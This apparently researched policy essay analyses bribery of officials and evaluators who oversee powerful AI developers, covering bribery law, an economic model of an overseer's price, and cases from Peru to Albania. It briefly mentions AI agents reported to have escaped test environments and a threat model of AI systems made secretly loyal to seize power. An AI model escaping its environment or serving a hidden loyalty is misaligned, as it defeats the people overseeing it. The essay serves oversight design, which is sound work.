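# Bribery of Officials Who Oversee Powerful AI Institutions, and How It Would Be Detected

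## Who oversees powerful AI institutions, and what counts as bribing them

Bribery means offering, giving, seeking or accepting anything of value in return for influence over an official decision. A growing number of these decisions concern powerful AI institutions, meaning the companies, state projects and public agencies that build or run AI systems with great economic, military or administrative consequences. An overseer is anyone with authority to approve, inspect, audit, license or stop such an institution's work. Bribery law treats overseers who are public officials quite differently from those who are private auditors or company board members.

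In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Fable and Mythos, two models made by the AI company Anthropic, and forced both off public access, according to the Center for American Progress, an advocacy think tank. Such a restriction ends only when an official agrees to restore public access. If that decision rested with one reviewer, Anthropic and its investors would gain from a quick approval, a rival developer would gain from a slow one, and a foreign intelligence service might only want to read the test results in the reviewer's file. The episode illustrates the power such a reviewer holds, but it is not evidence that anyone attempted bribery.

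### Who can decide what

The European Commission and its AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, have the widest formal powers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Office began with formal requests for information, sending the first on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). On 6 November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic further about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said information requests always come first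 and investigations are possible.

An official who requests information from an AI company has a lot of discretion, even though a request seems minor compared with a fine. The official chooses which incidents to ask about, whether to follow up on an evasive answer, and when to close the file. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter from three civil society groups who complain that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. If they are right, a company could benefit from bribing an official simply not to check its declaration. The number of European overseers is also growing. Since 2 December, national authorities and the AI Office have shared enforcement of a new ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, with fines of up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated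 nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

In the United States no federal statute requires approval before a developer releases a model. The executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary framework and, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), imposed no licensing or preclearance. In practice the government seems to have gone further than the order's text. Reddy, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, writes that within a few weeks it had used the voluntary system to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models, and the Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished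 in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covers. They also cannot tell whether a given decision departed from it.

Two federal bodies supply much of the technical judgement: the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department, and the Super Intelligence Security Center of the National Security Agency (NSA). National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices for handling AI incidents, which the two bodies and the government's cybersecurity agency issued on 16 October. CAISSI's position looks weak. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a repost that deserves some caution, reports that CAISSI has an acting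 director and a budget of $10 million a year, that it has stopped publishing its assessments, and that its staff have had to report informally to a White House office. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release, by agreement with the developers, but it cannot block a release.

The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would change the American position by requiring developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, for a 30-day review that could be extended by another 30 days. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* adds that developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. A corrupt reviewer could therefore take a bribe to let the deadline pass,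 and a delay is much harder to prove criminal than a false approval.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department, separately oversees exports of advanced AI chips. It grants or refuses export licences in consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. In January 2026 it replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some chips bound for China, which leaves more to the judgement of individual officers.

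Private overseers mostly hold a different kind of power, which is to write findings. The frontier-AI laws of California and Illinois both allow for outside auditors. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but does not require them to hire any.

Companies have also begun to let evaluators work inside their offices. At Anthropic, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have company hardware and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio,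 for example, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ a good deal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of six weeks. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual team members and chooses which of its staff they may speak to. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

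These terms don't let evaluators stop a release. Their findings still influence people who can act, since the AI Act requires makers of very capable models to use external experts, as Virkkunen told ECO. A softened report could therefore mislead a regulator who had not been bribed.

Boards come closest to having the power to stop an AI company from within. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls its commercial arm, and conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted in 2025 let a safety committee of the foundation's board halt a release. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, only two of the foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the commercial board. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company, can choose a majority of the directors.

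Some of the strongest oversight posts have been proposed but do not exist yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under a US–China Executive Council. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic in a run) and require approval and monitoring of runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 processors outside a monitored site. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board with binding authority over the training of new models in a project run by the US government. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which the open letter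 in Uuk asks the EU to support.

### What separates a bribe from its neighbours

A bribe requires an intended exchange of something of value for an official decision. The thing of value can be money, but it can also be a job for the official's daughter, a research grant, early access to a model or discounted shares. The exchange need not happen, since most statutes also punish an offer that the overseer rejects or a request that the company rejects. If a chip exporter promises a licensing officer a consultancy for approving a shipment and she agrees, both have committed the offence, even if her superior later refuses the licence.

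A gratuity, unlike a bribe, involves no prior agreement. Suppose an export officer approves a shipment on its merits, and three months later the exporter pays for her holiday, having never mentioned it before. No bargain distorted her decision, but the gift may well distort her next one, which is the usual reason for forbidding such gifts.

In extortion, the official applies the pressure. An inspector might tell a developer that its safety file will take another year unless the firm hires his brother's consultancy. The developer is at least partly a victim, so it may have a strong motive to report him, unlike two people who both profit from a bribe and want to keep it secret. In practice, extortion and bribery are hard to separate, because a company that pays to end the delay may also get a more lenient inspection than it deserved.

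A conflict of interest exists when a private interest could sway someone's judgement, even if no transaction takes place. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to evaluate Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

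An AI company can also own part of its evaluator or try to buy it. OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion in the summer of 2026, months before Goodfire became one of its assessors, and Anthropic had invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, which relays reporting by The Information. A rule about the evaluator's shareholdings would not cover either case. Goodfire turned the purchase down, and neither fact is evidence of a bribe, but a reader of Goodfire's findings would want to know both.

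Lobbying is an attempt to change a decision by argument. A developer that sends the AI Office a paper on why its model poses little risk is lobbying, even if the paper is self-serving. The AI Act gives commercial views a formal role through its Advisory Forum. Uuk reports that one of the two co-chairs the Forum elected in November is an executive at an AI analytics company. Lobbying starts to become bribery when the lobbyist also offers the official a personal benefit.

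Later employment is harder to classify as bribery, because skilled AI overseers have few possible employers and the companies they oversee are among the best. A tester does nothing corrupt merely by leaving CAISSI for a developer, but if the developer promised her the job in return for a favourable assessment, the job is a bribe. Most real cases would presumably fall in between, with the tester hoping for a job and the developer hinting at one. US law addresses part of this problem by prohibiting federal employees from working on matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating a job. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols for assessors.

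Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer gradually comes to favour the interests of those it oversees. For example, if an institute can test models only when developers invite it, its staff may learn which findings offend developers and, over several years, stop looking for them. Tools for detecting hidden payments would find nothing because no one was paid, but the harm could exceed that of a single bribe.

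### Where the law draws the line

The UN Convention against Corruption, which nearly every state has joined, has stricter requirements for bribery of a state's own officials than for bribery of foreign officials, and its requirements for private-sector bribery are the weakest. Article 15 requires states to criminalise both bribing their own public officials and the officials' acceptance of bribes. Article 16 requires them to criminalise bribing foreign officials and officials of public international organisations, but only when the payer seeks business or some other undue advantage in international business. States only have to consider criminalising the acceptance of such bribes. Under Article 21, they also only have to consider criminalising the payment or acceptance of bribes within the private sector.

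The main bribery statute for US federal overseers is section 201 of title 18 of the US Code. Bribery carries up to 15 years in prison, and a gratuity for an official act carries up to two. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of "official act". While Bob McDonnell was governor of Virginia, he and his wife accepted about $175,000 in gifts and loans from a businessman who wanted state universities to study his dietary supplement. McDonnell arranged meetings and hosted an event for him. The Court unanimously threw out the convictions. It held that an official act is a decision or action on a specific matter that involves a formal exercise of governmental power, and that arranging a meeting is not enough on its own. An official act can still include pressing a colleague to make such a decision, or giving advice that the official intends as the basis for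 such a decision.

On that test, a chip-licensing officer performs an official act when she approves a shipment, and so does the engineer who writes the assessment she relies on. A tester at CAISSI is a harder case. As long as the release framework is voluntary and staff report informally, a defence lawyer could argue that a tester who commented favourably on a model exercised no formal power. Section 201 also covers payments that induce an official to breach a lawful duty, so prosecutors could rely on that instead. But they would need to show what the duty was, which is difficult when the framework is unpublished.

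*Snyder v. United States* (2024) concerned section 666 of the same title, which covers state and local officials and also the agents of any organisation that receives more than $10,000 a year in federal funds. James Snyder, a mayor in Indiana, took $13,000 from a truck dealer after his city bought trucks from the dealer. The Court held by six votes to three that section 666 covers bribes but not gratuities. A California official who enforces that state's AI law could therefore accept a reward for a past decision without breaking section 666, if there was no earlier agreement, though state law and ethics rules may still forbid it. The ruling did not remove the gratuity offence for federal officials.

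Britain's Bribery Act 2010 instead prohibits offering or accepting an advantage for the improper performance of a function. The function can be public or connected with a business, as long as a reasonable person would expect good faith, impartiality or trustworthiness from whoever performs it. A private evaluator fits that description about as well as a civil servant does. Section 6 separately covers bribery of foreign public officials. Under Section 7, a company that does part of its business in the UK is liable for failing to prevent bribery on its behalf anywhere in the world, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures in place.

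| Overseer | Law that most plainly applies | Where it may run out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office staff | National bribery law, which EU states must extend to EU officials | The Union has no criminal court of its own |
| US chip-licensing officers, CAISSI and NSA testers | Section 201, for bribes and gratuities | Informal advice in a voluntary process |
| US state officials | State law; section 666 where federal funds are present | Gratuities, under section 666 |
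| Auditors and embedded evaluators | Commercial bribery law; the UK Act where it has jurisdiction | Payments that the auditor's employer approves |
| Directors and trustees | Fiduciary duties; sometimes commercial bribery law | Few people may have standing to sue |
| Treaty inspectors (proposed) | Whatever the treaty and the inspectors' home states provide | Payments by a state with no business motive |

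The row that looks weakest to me, based on the wording of these statutes, deserves a detailed explanation in the main text rather than a footnote.

For auditors and embedded evaluators, the relevant law is commercial bribery law, which developed to protect employers from disloyal staff. Section 641.3 of the California Penal Code applies to an employee who takes more than $250 from an outsider, without the employer's knowledge or consent, in return for using his or her position for the outsider's benefit. It also requires an intent to injure or defraud an employer or a competitor. An evaluator who secretly takes a developer's money to drop a finding probably fits. But if the evaluator's firm agrees to soften the report to keep the contract, nobody has betrayed an employer, and the people who relied on the report were never party to the arrangement. Federal prosecutors can sometimes charge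 private bribery as honest-services fraud, but that offence also requires a breach of duty to someone.

Public bribery law can cover some private overseers. In *Dixson v. United States* (1984), the Supreme Court treated officers of a private nonprofit as public officials under section 201 because they administered federal grant money. A contractor who tests models for CAISSI might well count too, and an evaluation nonprofit with enough federal funding would come under section 666. A legislature that requires audits could also settle the matter by declaring that auditors perform a public function under bribery law.

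Directors and trustees owe fiduciary duties, which forbid them to profit secretly from their position. The usual remedies are civil. A court can remove a director or make him hand over the profit, but only if someone brings a case. An attorney general could bring one against a director of OpenAI's foundation, which is a charity. If a private company set up the trust, who can sue depends much more on the terms of the trust.

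If a government bribed one of the treaty inspectors that Scher and colleagues propose, so that the inspector would overlook a hidden training run, it would be seeking a military or political advantage. Article 16 of the UN convention concerns advantages in international business. It also requires states only to consider making it a crime for the inspector to accept the money. The treaty would therefore need its own bribery offence, covering payments by states as well as companies, and would have to specify which country prosecutes.

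## Estimating how strong the temptation is

Whether bribery laws deter an official depends on what she could gain from a bribe, what she could lose, and how likely investigators are to prove she took it. Economists' simple model of this choice can't predict whether a particular person will take a bribe, but it helps identify which safeguards could make a difference when a decision is worth far more than the official earns.

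### The official's price and the payer's limit

The model goes back to Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, who asked how a government should pay the people who enforce its laws. Suppose someone offers an official a bribe *b*. With probability *p*, investigators discover and prove it. She then forfeits the bribe and also loses *L*, which covers her salary and pension, her later career, any fine, and whatever she would pay to stay out of prison. With probability 1 − *p* she keeps the money. On average she gains (1 − *p*)*b* and loses *pL*, so she breaks even when

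*b* = *pL*/(1 − *p*).

Most people would want something extra for doing what they believe is wrong. If *m* is this extra amount, the smallest bribe an official will accept is *pL*/(1 − *p*) + *m*. For many officials, *m* is presumably larger than any realistic offer.

Becker and Stigler used the same reasoning to work out pay. If dismissal is the only punishment, *L* is how much more the job pays than the official's next best job. She stays honest as long as this premium is at least *b*(1 − *p*)/*p*. For an expected bribe of $1 million and a *p* of 0.3, that comes to about $2.3 million. The government doesn't need to pay this much every year, because an official early in her career also risks losing future premiums. Most of the money can wait until the end of her career, for example as a pension that she forfeits if she is caught taking bribes. Becker and Stigler add that the government can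 recover the cost by charging recruits an entrance fee. A government probably wouldn't charge AI examiners such a fee, but forfeitable pensions are quite ordinary.

The payer's side needs two more numbers: *V*, the value of the decision to the payer, and *P*, the payer's penalty if investigators prove the bribe. If discovery also costs the payer the benefit of the decision, bribery is profitable when

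(1 − *p*)*V* > *b* + *pP*.

Any bribe above the official's price and below (1 − *p*)*V* − *pP* leaves both the official and the briber better off. The official's price doesn't depend on *V*, and she may not know what *V* is.

### A worked example

Suppose one official decides whether a developer can release a model this month or must wait until next month. The developer has a yearly revenue of $50 billion, and the model would add 5% to it. Releasing a month earlier is then worth 5% of $50 billion divided by 12, or about $208 million. The official's *L* is $3 million. All these figures are hypothetical, and the calculation also assumes that:

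- the extra revenue is all profit, and the developer can't make up for a lost month later;
- the official delivers the approval once she accepts the bribe, and nobody else can block it;
- both parties face the same *p* and care only about the average outcome;
- proof of the bribe costs the official the bribe and *L*, and costs the payer the month's gain and *P*;
- the official has no moral cost, the payment is free to arrange, and punishment is immediate.

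If the detection probability *p* is 0.1, the official's price is about $0.33 million. If *p* is 0.3, the price is about $1.3 million, still less than 1% of what the developer gains. Even then, if the payer faced no penalty, the developer would expect to come out about $145 million ahead.

The official would refuse an offer of the whole $208 million only if *p* were near 0.99. A developer that expects to lose its gain if the bribe is discovered wouldn't offer that much, so a *p* of about 0.89 would be enough to prevent the deal. No enforcement agency is likely to get near either figure.

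Penalising the payer works at much more ordinary detection probabilities. At a *p* of 0.3, a penalty above about $486 million removes the developer's gain, or about $482 million after counting the cost of the bribe. A company with $50 billion in revenue could pay that. If the government instead relied on the official's pay to make her refuse $208 million, it would have to pay that one official a Becker–Stigler premium of about $486 million.

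One assumption is that all the extra revenue is profit, but with a profit margin of 20%, the month would be worth only about $42 million. Another is that the developer loses its gain if the bribe is discovered, but if investigators prove the bribe years later, the developer has already earned the money and may well keep it. The table gives the smallest penalty that removes the developer's gain in each case.

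| Detection probability | Official's price | Penalty, original assumptions | Penalty, 20% margin | Penalty, developer keeps its gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.33 million | $1,872 million | $372 million | $2,080 million |
| 0.3 | $1.3 million | $482 million | $93 million | $690 million |
| 0.5 | $3 million | $202 million | $36 million | $411 million |

The last column may be the most realistic, because enforcement is slow. The OECD's *Foreign Bribery Report* (2014) analysed 427 penalties for bribing foreign officials. In the cases that ended in 2013, the penalty came an average of 7.3 years after the last criminal act.

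The example also leaves out the risk that the official reports the offer. Suppose every official either accepts or reports, and a report always leads to the penalty. With a penalty of $200 million and a *p* of 0.3, the developer expects to gain about $85 million from an official who accepts. It would still lose money on average by making the offer if the chance that she reports it is above about 30%. A much smaller penalty can therefore be enough to deter bribery if officials are likely to report offers.

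In theory, a government could set enormous penalties instead of monitoring. *Employee crime and the monitoring puzzle* points out that the simplest economic theories of crime recommend this, yet firms spend considerable resources watching their own staff. One likely reason is that courts will impose only so large a penalty and offenders can pay only so much. A start-up with one model and little cash can't pay $482 million, and its founders may expect the company to fail anyway if the model comes out late.

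### When the official has to look for the problem

So far the official has only had to approve or refuse. An AI evaluator must first find out whether a model is dangerous, and that takes effort. *Corruptible Law Enforcers* (Mookherjee and Png, 1995) studies a similar problem. A factory chooses how much to pollute, and an inspector chooses how hard to look for the pollution and can take a bribe not to report it.

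Mookherjee and Png found that a higher penalty for corruption can increase pollution. The prospect of a bribe gives a factory inspector a reason to look for violations, because he has to find one before he can collect a bribe. If a higher penalty makes bribes less profitable but doesn't stop them, he may look less hard, and the factory can pollute more. Mookherjee and Png still recommend eliminating bribery, which they call an inefficient way to motivate inspectors.

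An evaluator who searches an AI model for dangerous capabilities could respond in the same way, by running fewer tests. She would then have no damaging result to hide and no need for a bribe. Most evaluators presumably have reasons to search that the inspector in the theoretical model lacks, such as professional pride and reputation, so the effect may be weaker for them. Still, it would be a mistake to judge an anti-bribery rule by whether bribery falls without also checking whether evaluators find as many problems as before.

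*Corruptible Law Enforcers* proposes making it more profitable for an inspector to report a violation than to take a bribe. Becker and Stigler had proposed something similar, with enforcers sharing in the compensation that victims claim. *Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) shows that such rewards can partly or completely offset bribery but also encourage enforcers to frame innocent people, so the best reward may be fairly low. An evaluator who earned a bonus for each dangerous capability reported would have a reason to exaggerate ambiguous results, and could threaten a developer with a bad report. The bonus would also have to compete with the developer's potential bribe, which is tens of millions of dollars in the worked example.

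### What payers have paid

The best evidence on how much it costs to bribe officials comes from Peru. Vladimiro Montesinos ran the country's secret police under President Alberto Fujimori and bribed judges, politicians and broadcasters to keep Fujimori in power. He demanded receipts, had some recipients sign contracts, and secretly filmed many of the meetings. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare the bribes he paid between 1998 and 2000. The data come from the briber's own files, whereas most data on bribery come from cases that investigators happened to uncover. However, the figures for judges are incomplete.

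Montesinos usually paid judges on the higher courts $5,000 to $10,000 a month, or two to three times their official salaries. Most politicians received $5,000 to $20,000 a month, while a congressman officially earned about $4,500 plus the same amount for expenses. Channel 4, the most popular television channel, received $1.5 million a month. Each month, Montesinos spent less than $300,000 on a majority in Congress, roughly $250,000 on judges, and more than $3 million on television.

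McMillan and Zoido attribute the difference mainly to how easily Montesinos could replace the people he was bribing. Fujimori's party had won 51 of 120 seats and needed ten more votes. Montesinos paid 12 opposition members to change parties and another five to stay in theirs and inform on their colleagues. If one had asked for too much, he could have turned to another of the 69 opposition members. In the Supreme Court, he needed only three of the five judges hearing a case for a majority, and by 1997 about 73% of all judges held provisional posts from which the government could dismiss them. Because he had more potential sellers than he needed, he could pay each one little more than the value they put on their own reputations.

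Montesinos needed every widely watched television channel, however, because a single independent one could expose him. Each owner could therefore demand a share of everything Montesinos stood to gain. He left one small cable channel alone, perhaps because it had only tens of thousands of viewers or because its owners would have refused. In September 2000 that channel repeatedly broadcast a tape of him paying a congressman, other channels followed, and the government fell.

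In the model's terms, judges and politicians received something close to *pL*/(1 − *p*) + *m*. Their *p* was probably low while the man paying them also ran the secret police. Broadcasters received part of *V*. Television owners were also richer than judges, which may have raised their price, but McMillan and Zoido doubt that wealth is the whole explanation because many of the channels were deeply in debt.

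If only one official can approve an AI model, her position is more like a broadcaster's than a judge's, and she might hold out for a large part of the $208 million. If any one of 20 officials could approve it, the developer would only need to bribe whoever would accept the smallest bribe. The average official's honesty would then matter less than that of the most corruptible one, though a developer looking for that person would risk approaching someone who would report the attempt.

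Broader data give less support to this account of bargaining power. *What Determines the Return to Bribery?* (Cheung, Rau and Stouraitis, 2021) compares bribes from cases around the world with the rise in the payer's stock market value when it won the contract. BAE Systems, for example, reportedly paid $179 million to an adviser of South Africa's defence minister to win a $2.5 billion order for fighter aircraft. Around the announcements, its market value rose by $1.484 billion more than it would have if its shares had moved with the general market, or about $8 for each dollar of the reported bribe.

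In some of their tests, Cheung and colleagues found that firms gained more when they bribed presidents and prime ministers. If powerful officials took a larger share, these firms should have gained less. The researchers suggest that such officials may be better able to deliver what they promise. But being able to deliver a contract is not quite the same as being the only person who can block one, so the Peruvian evidence seems the closer comparison for a sole reviewer, even though it comes from one country and one payer.

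In both large samples, bribes were usually a modest fraction of the value of the business they secured. Across the 195 cases in Cheung and colleagues, the median bribe was $4 million, or 2.6% of the project's value. In the 55 cases where the OECD had figures for both the bribe and the transaction, bribes averaged 10.9% of the transaction's value and 34.5% of the profits, but in 29 cases they were below 5% of the transaction's value.

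In the worked example, 2.6% of the $208 million would be about $5.4 million and 10.9% about $23 million, both much more than the official's price of $1.3 million. Officials in real cases may have been paid more because they had more to lose or because they bargained for a share of the gain. The comparison is also rough, because 57% of the OECD's cases concerned public procurement and only 6% licences or authorisations. Cheung and colleagues found that firms gained less from bribes for favours without competing bidders, such as licences and regulatory exemptions, perhaps because those favours were worth less to begin with. That would hardly be true of permission to release a leading AI model.

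Bribery does not always profit the payer. In the study by Cheung and colleagues, the median firm gained about as much in market value as it paid in the bribe. The average net gain was $122 million, mostly because of a few very profitable deals. A bribe for a decision about a frontier model would probably be closer to those few deals than to the median.

Penalties have often been too small to make bribery unprofitable. The OECD could compare financial penalties with profits in 37 cases, and in 17 of them the penalty was less than half of the profit. A payer facing such a penalty can still profit after a conviction, at least before legal costs and damage to its reputation, so in the model even a *p* of 1 would not deter it.

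### Why bribes can be so small

The economist Gordon Tullock pointed out that democratic politicians seem to receive far less for favours than the favours are worth, which others later called the Tullock paradox. The model partly explains this, because the smallest bribe an official will accept depends on what she could lose, not on what the payer could gain. If several officials can provide the same favour, competition keeps the bribe near that minimum.

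Cheung and colleagues review several other explanations. A payer who needs a majority has to assemble a group of legislators, which is risky, and any of them might take the money and break their promise. A firm can also offer a politician something other than cash, such as voters' support, or can get its way by threatening to fund an opponent. In their own data, what firms gained did not depend on how democratic the country was.

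Recorded sums also omit part of the price. One member of Peru's elections board negotiated jobs for his wife and son and the cost of his daughter's education in the United States, and Montesinos added a first-class air ticket for her. Montesinos usually paid in monthly instalments, so a single receipt can greatly understate the total. Large sums are harder to spend without attracting attention, and if *p* rises with the size of the bribe, an official may reasonably prefer a smaller one.

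A small payment to an AI overseer is weak evidence that little was at stake. A $20,000 consulting contract for a licensing officer's husband could plausibly buy an approval worth thousands of times as much.

### Whether better pay helps

Higher pay gives an official more to lose, but in the model its effect depends on the chance of detection, *p*. Raising *L* by $1 million raises the official's price by about $429,000 when *p* is 0.3, by $111,000 when it is 0.1, and not at all when it is zero.

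The crackdown on corruption that Buenos Aires began in 1996 provides a test. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, tracked what the city's public hospitals paid for basic supplies. Because the products were standard, unusually high prices suggested that buyers were taking kickbacks. Prices fell by 15% in the first nine months, then rose again but remained 10% below their level before the crackdown. Buyers with higher wages did not pay lower prices than others while auditing was most intense, but they did once it settled at an intermediate level. The model would predict this, because very strict audits deter nearly everyone regardless of pay, while moderate audits are more likely to deter buyers who have more to lose.

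U4's *Pay for honesty*, a policy brief that draws on this research, concludes that higher wages are unlikely to work where officials generally go unpunished, and work best alongside basic auditing and prosecution.

An official who is caught also loses future bribes. In *Corruption Dynamics*, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2012) compared official records with a household survey to study an Indian public employment scheme in which a rise in the statutory wage gave officials more to steal. They found that officials who expected to steal more in future had a reason not to get caught now, which reduced the effect of the wage increase on theft by roughly 64%. They call this the golden goose effect.

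The same reasoning suggests that temptation is strongest when an official has one very valuable decision to make and no career in the post to protect. Some evaluators now working inside AI companies have placements of only a few weeks or months. Their reputation as evaluators and their hope of future work in the field may make up most of their *L*. A government could raise *L* by making their later certification depend on a clean record, which would cost much less than a higher salary.

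### How much goes undetected

The detection probability is the hardest number in the model to estimate, because nobody can count undetected bribes. The OECD could determine the size of the bribes in 224 of its cases, and they totaled $3.1 billion. It says these are only a small part of all bribes, but doesn't estimate the total.

An agency could roughly estimate its own *p* by reinvestigating a random sample of old approvals much more thoroughly than usual. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reinvestigation proved bribery in nine of every 1,000 approvals, while the agency's ordinary checks had found it in only three of every 1,000. The ordinary checks would then be catching about a third of the bribes, or less if the reinvestigation also missed some.

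For bribery of an AI overseer, a *p* of 0.3 is probably optimistic. A bribe for a favourable judgement may leave only a technical opinion that an honest expert could also have given, whereas a bribe for a supply contract may leave an inflated price that an auditor can compare with others. The model's *p* also requires that the bribe be proved as well as discovered. The 0.1 row of the table may therefore be safer for planning, though this is a guess.

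The value of *p* also changes over an official's life. Cheung and colleagues report that in most of their cases, the bribery came to light when authorities investigated the official, often after a change of government. An official with powerful friends may be quite safe for years and then suddenly exposed. If she expects those friends to lose the next election, she has more reason to refuse a bribe.

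### Who might pay for an AI decision

Developers are the most obvious payers of bribes and the easiest to deter with a large penalty, because they have assets to seize, licences to lose, and employees who might report the crime. Their *V* is usually commercial, so a regulator can estimate it from revenue and the length of a delay, as in the worked example.

A rival would pay for a delay or a refusal, which could give it a month in which customers have no better model to switch to. *p* is probably lower here because a corrupt delay is hard to prove. Investigators who only look at approvals would miss this kind of bribery.

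Foreign states are harder to deter. When a government seeks a military advantage, its *V* has no obvious monetary limit. Courts can rarely punish it, so *P* may be close to zero. It may not even need to influence an official's decision, since some bribes only buy information. Access to confidential information was the purpose in 4% of the OECD's cases. The remaining defences are the official's own risk, her moral cost, and arrangements that give no single official enough power to be worth bribing.

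Factions inside a government can use public money and may control the people who would investigate them. By 2000, Montesinos could spend about $1.1 million a month from the secret police budget without justifying it. He could also offer things that no company could, such as the presidency of the elections board, which he promised to a Supreme Court judge along with $10,000 a month. A faction that wanted an AI agency to approve a system for its own use could similarly offer promotion or protection from prosecution. For an official who accepts, *p* depends on how long the faction stays in power.

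Concentrated control over AI makes each of these payers willing to spend more. If ten developers share the $50 billion market equally and each needs approval for its own model, releasing a month earlier is worth about $21 million to each of them, on the same assumptions as before. If one developer has the whole market, it is worth $208 million, but the official's salary and pension are the same. Competitors can also help detect bribery, because they have the expertise to notice a suspicious approval and a motive to complain about it. A single dominant project would have no such competitors.

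In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe a more extreme possibility, that the leaders of an AI project could secretly make its systems loyal to themselves and eventually use them to seize power. They note that a few organisations, led by a small number of people, already control frontier AI development, and that rising costs or government centralisation could concentrate it further. Their scenarios require AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025. They recommend, among other measures, that developers audit models for secret loyalties.

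The people who conducted those audits would be especially attractive targets for a bribe. The payer would be seeking control of a state, so estimates based on revenue would not apply. Davidson and colleagues add that advanced AI could replace human workers who might otherwise have blown the whistle, which would lower *p*. A successful coup would also put the payer in charge of the courts and prosecutors, so the threat of later punishment would deter only a payer who expected the coup to fail.

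## What known cases show about payment and exposure

No court appears to have convicted anyone of bribing an overseer of a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable models. This is weak evidence that the overseers are honest, because most of their posts are very new. At the pace of the OECD's foreign bribery cases, a bribe paid in 2026 would not lead to a penalty until about 2033. There may also be investigations that have not been made public.

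The closest evidence comes from cases involving government technology contracts, state investment in chips, chip exports, financial auditing and drug testing in sport. Courts have ruled on some of these cases, while others involve only accusations.

### The agency behind Albania's AI minister

Albania's National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) runs much of the state's digital infrastructure, including the portal citizens use for public services. It also built Diella, a chatbot that Prime Minister Edi Rama named a "minister" in September 2025 to help keep corruption out of public tenders. Three months later, the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, were under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders.

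The investigation into the agency behind Albania's AI minister covers 19 tenders with a combined ceiling of about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, alleges that the agency's leaders chose winners in advance and inflated prices. The money allegedly went to companies linked to two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj. Prosecutors also allege kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project.

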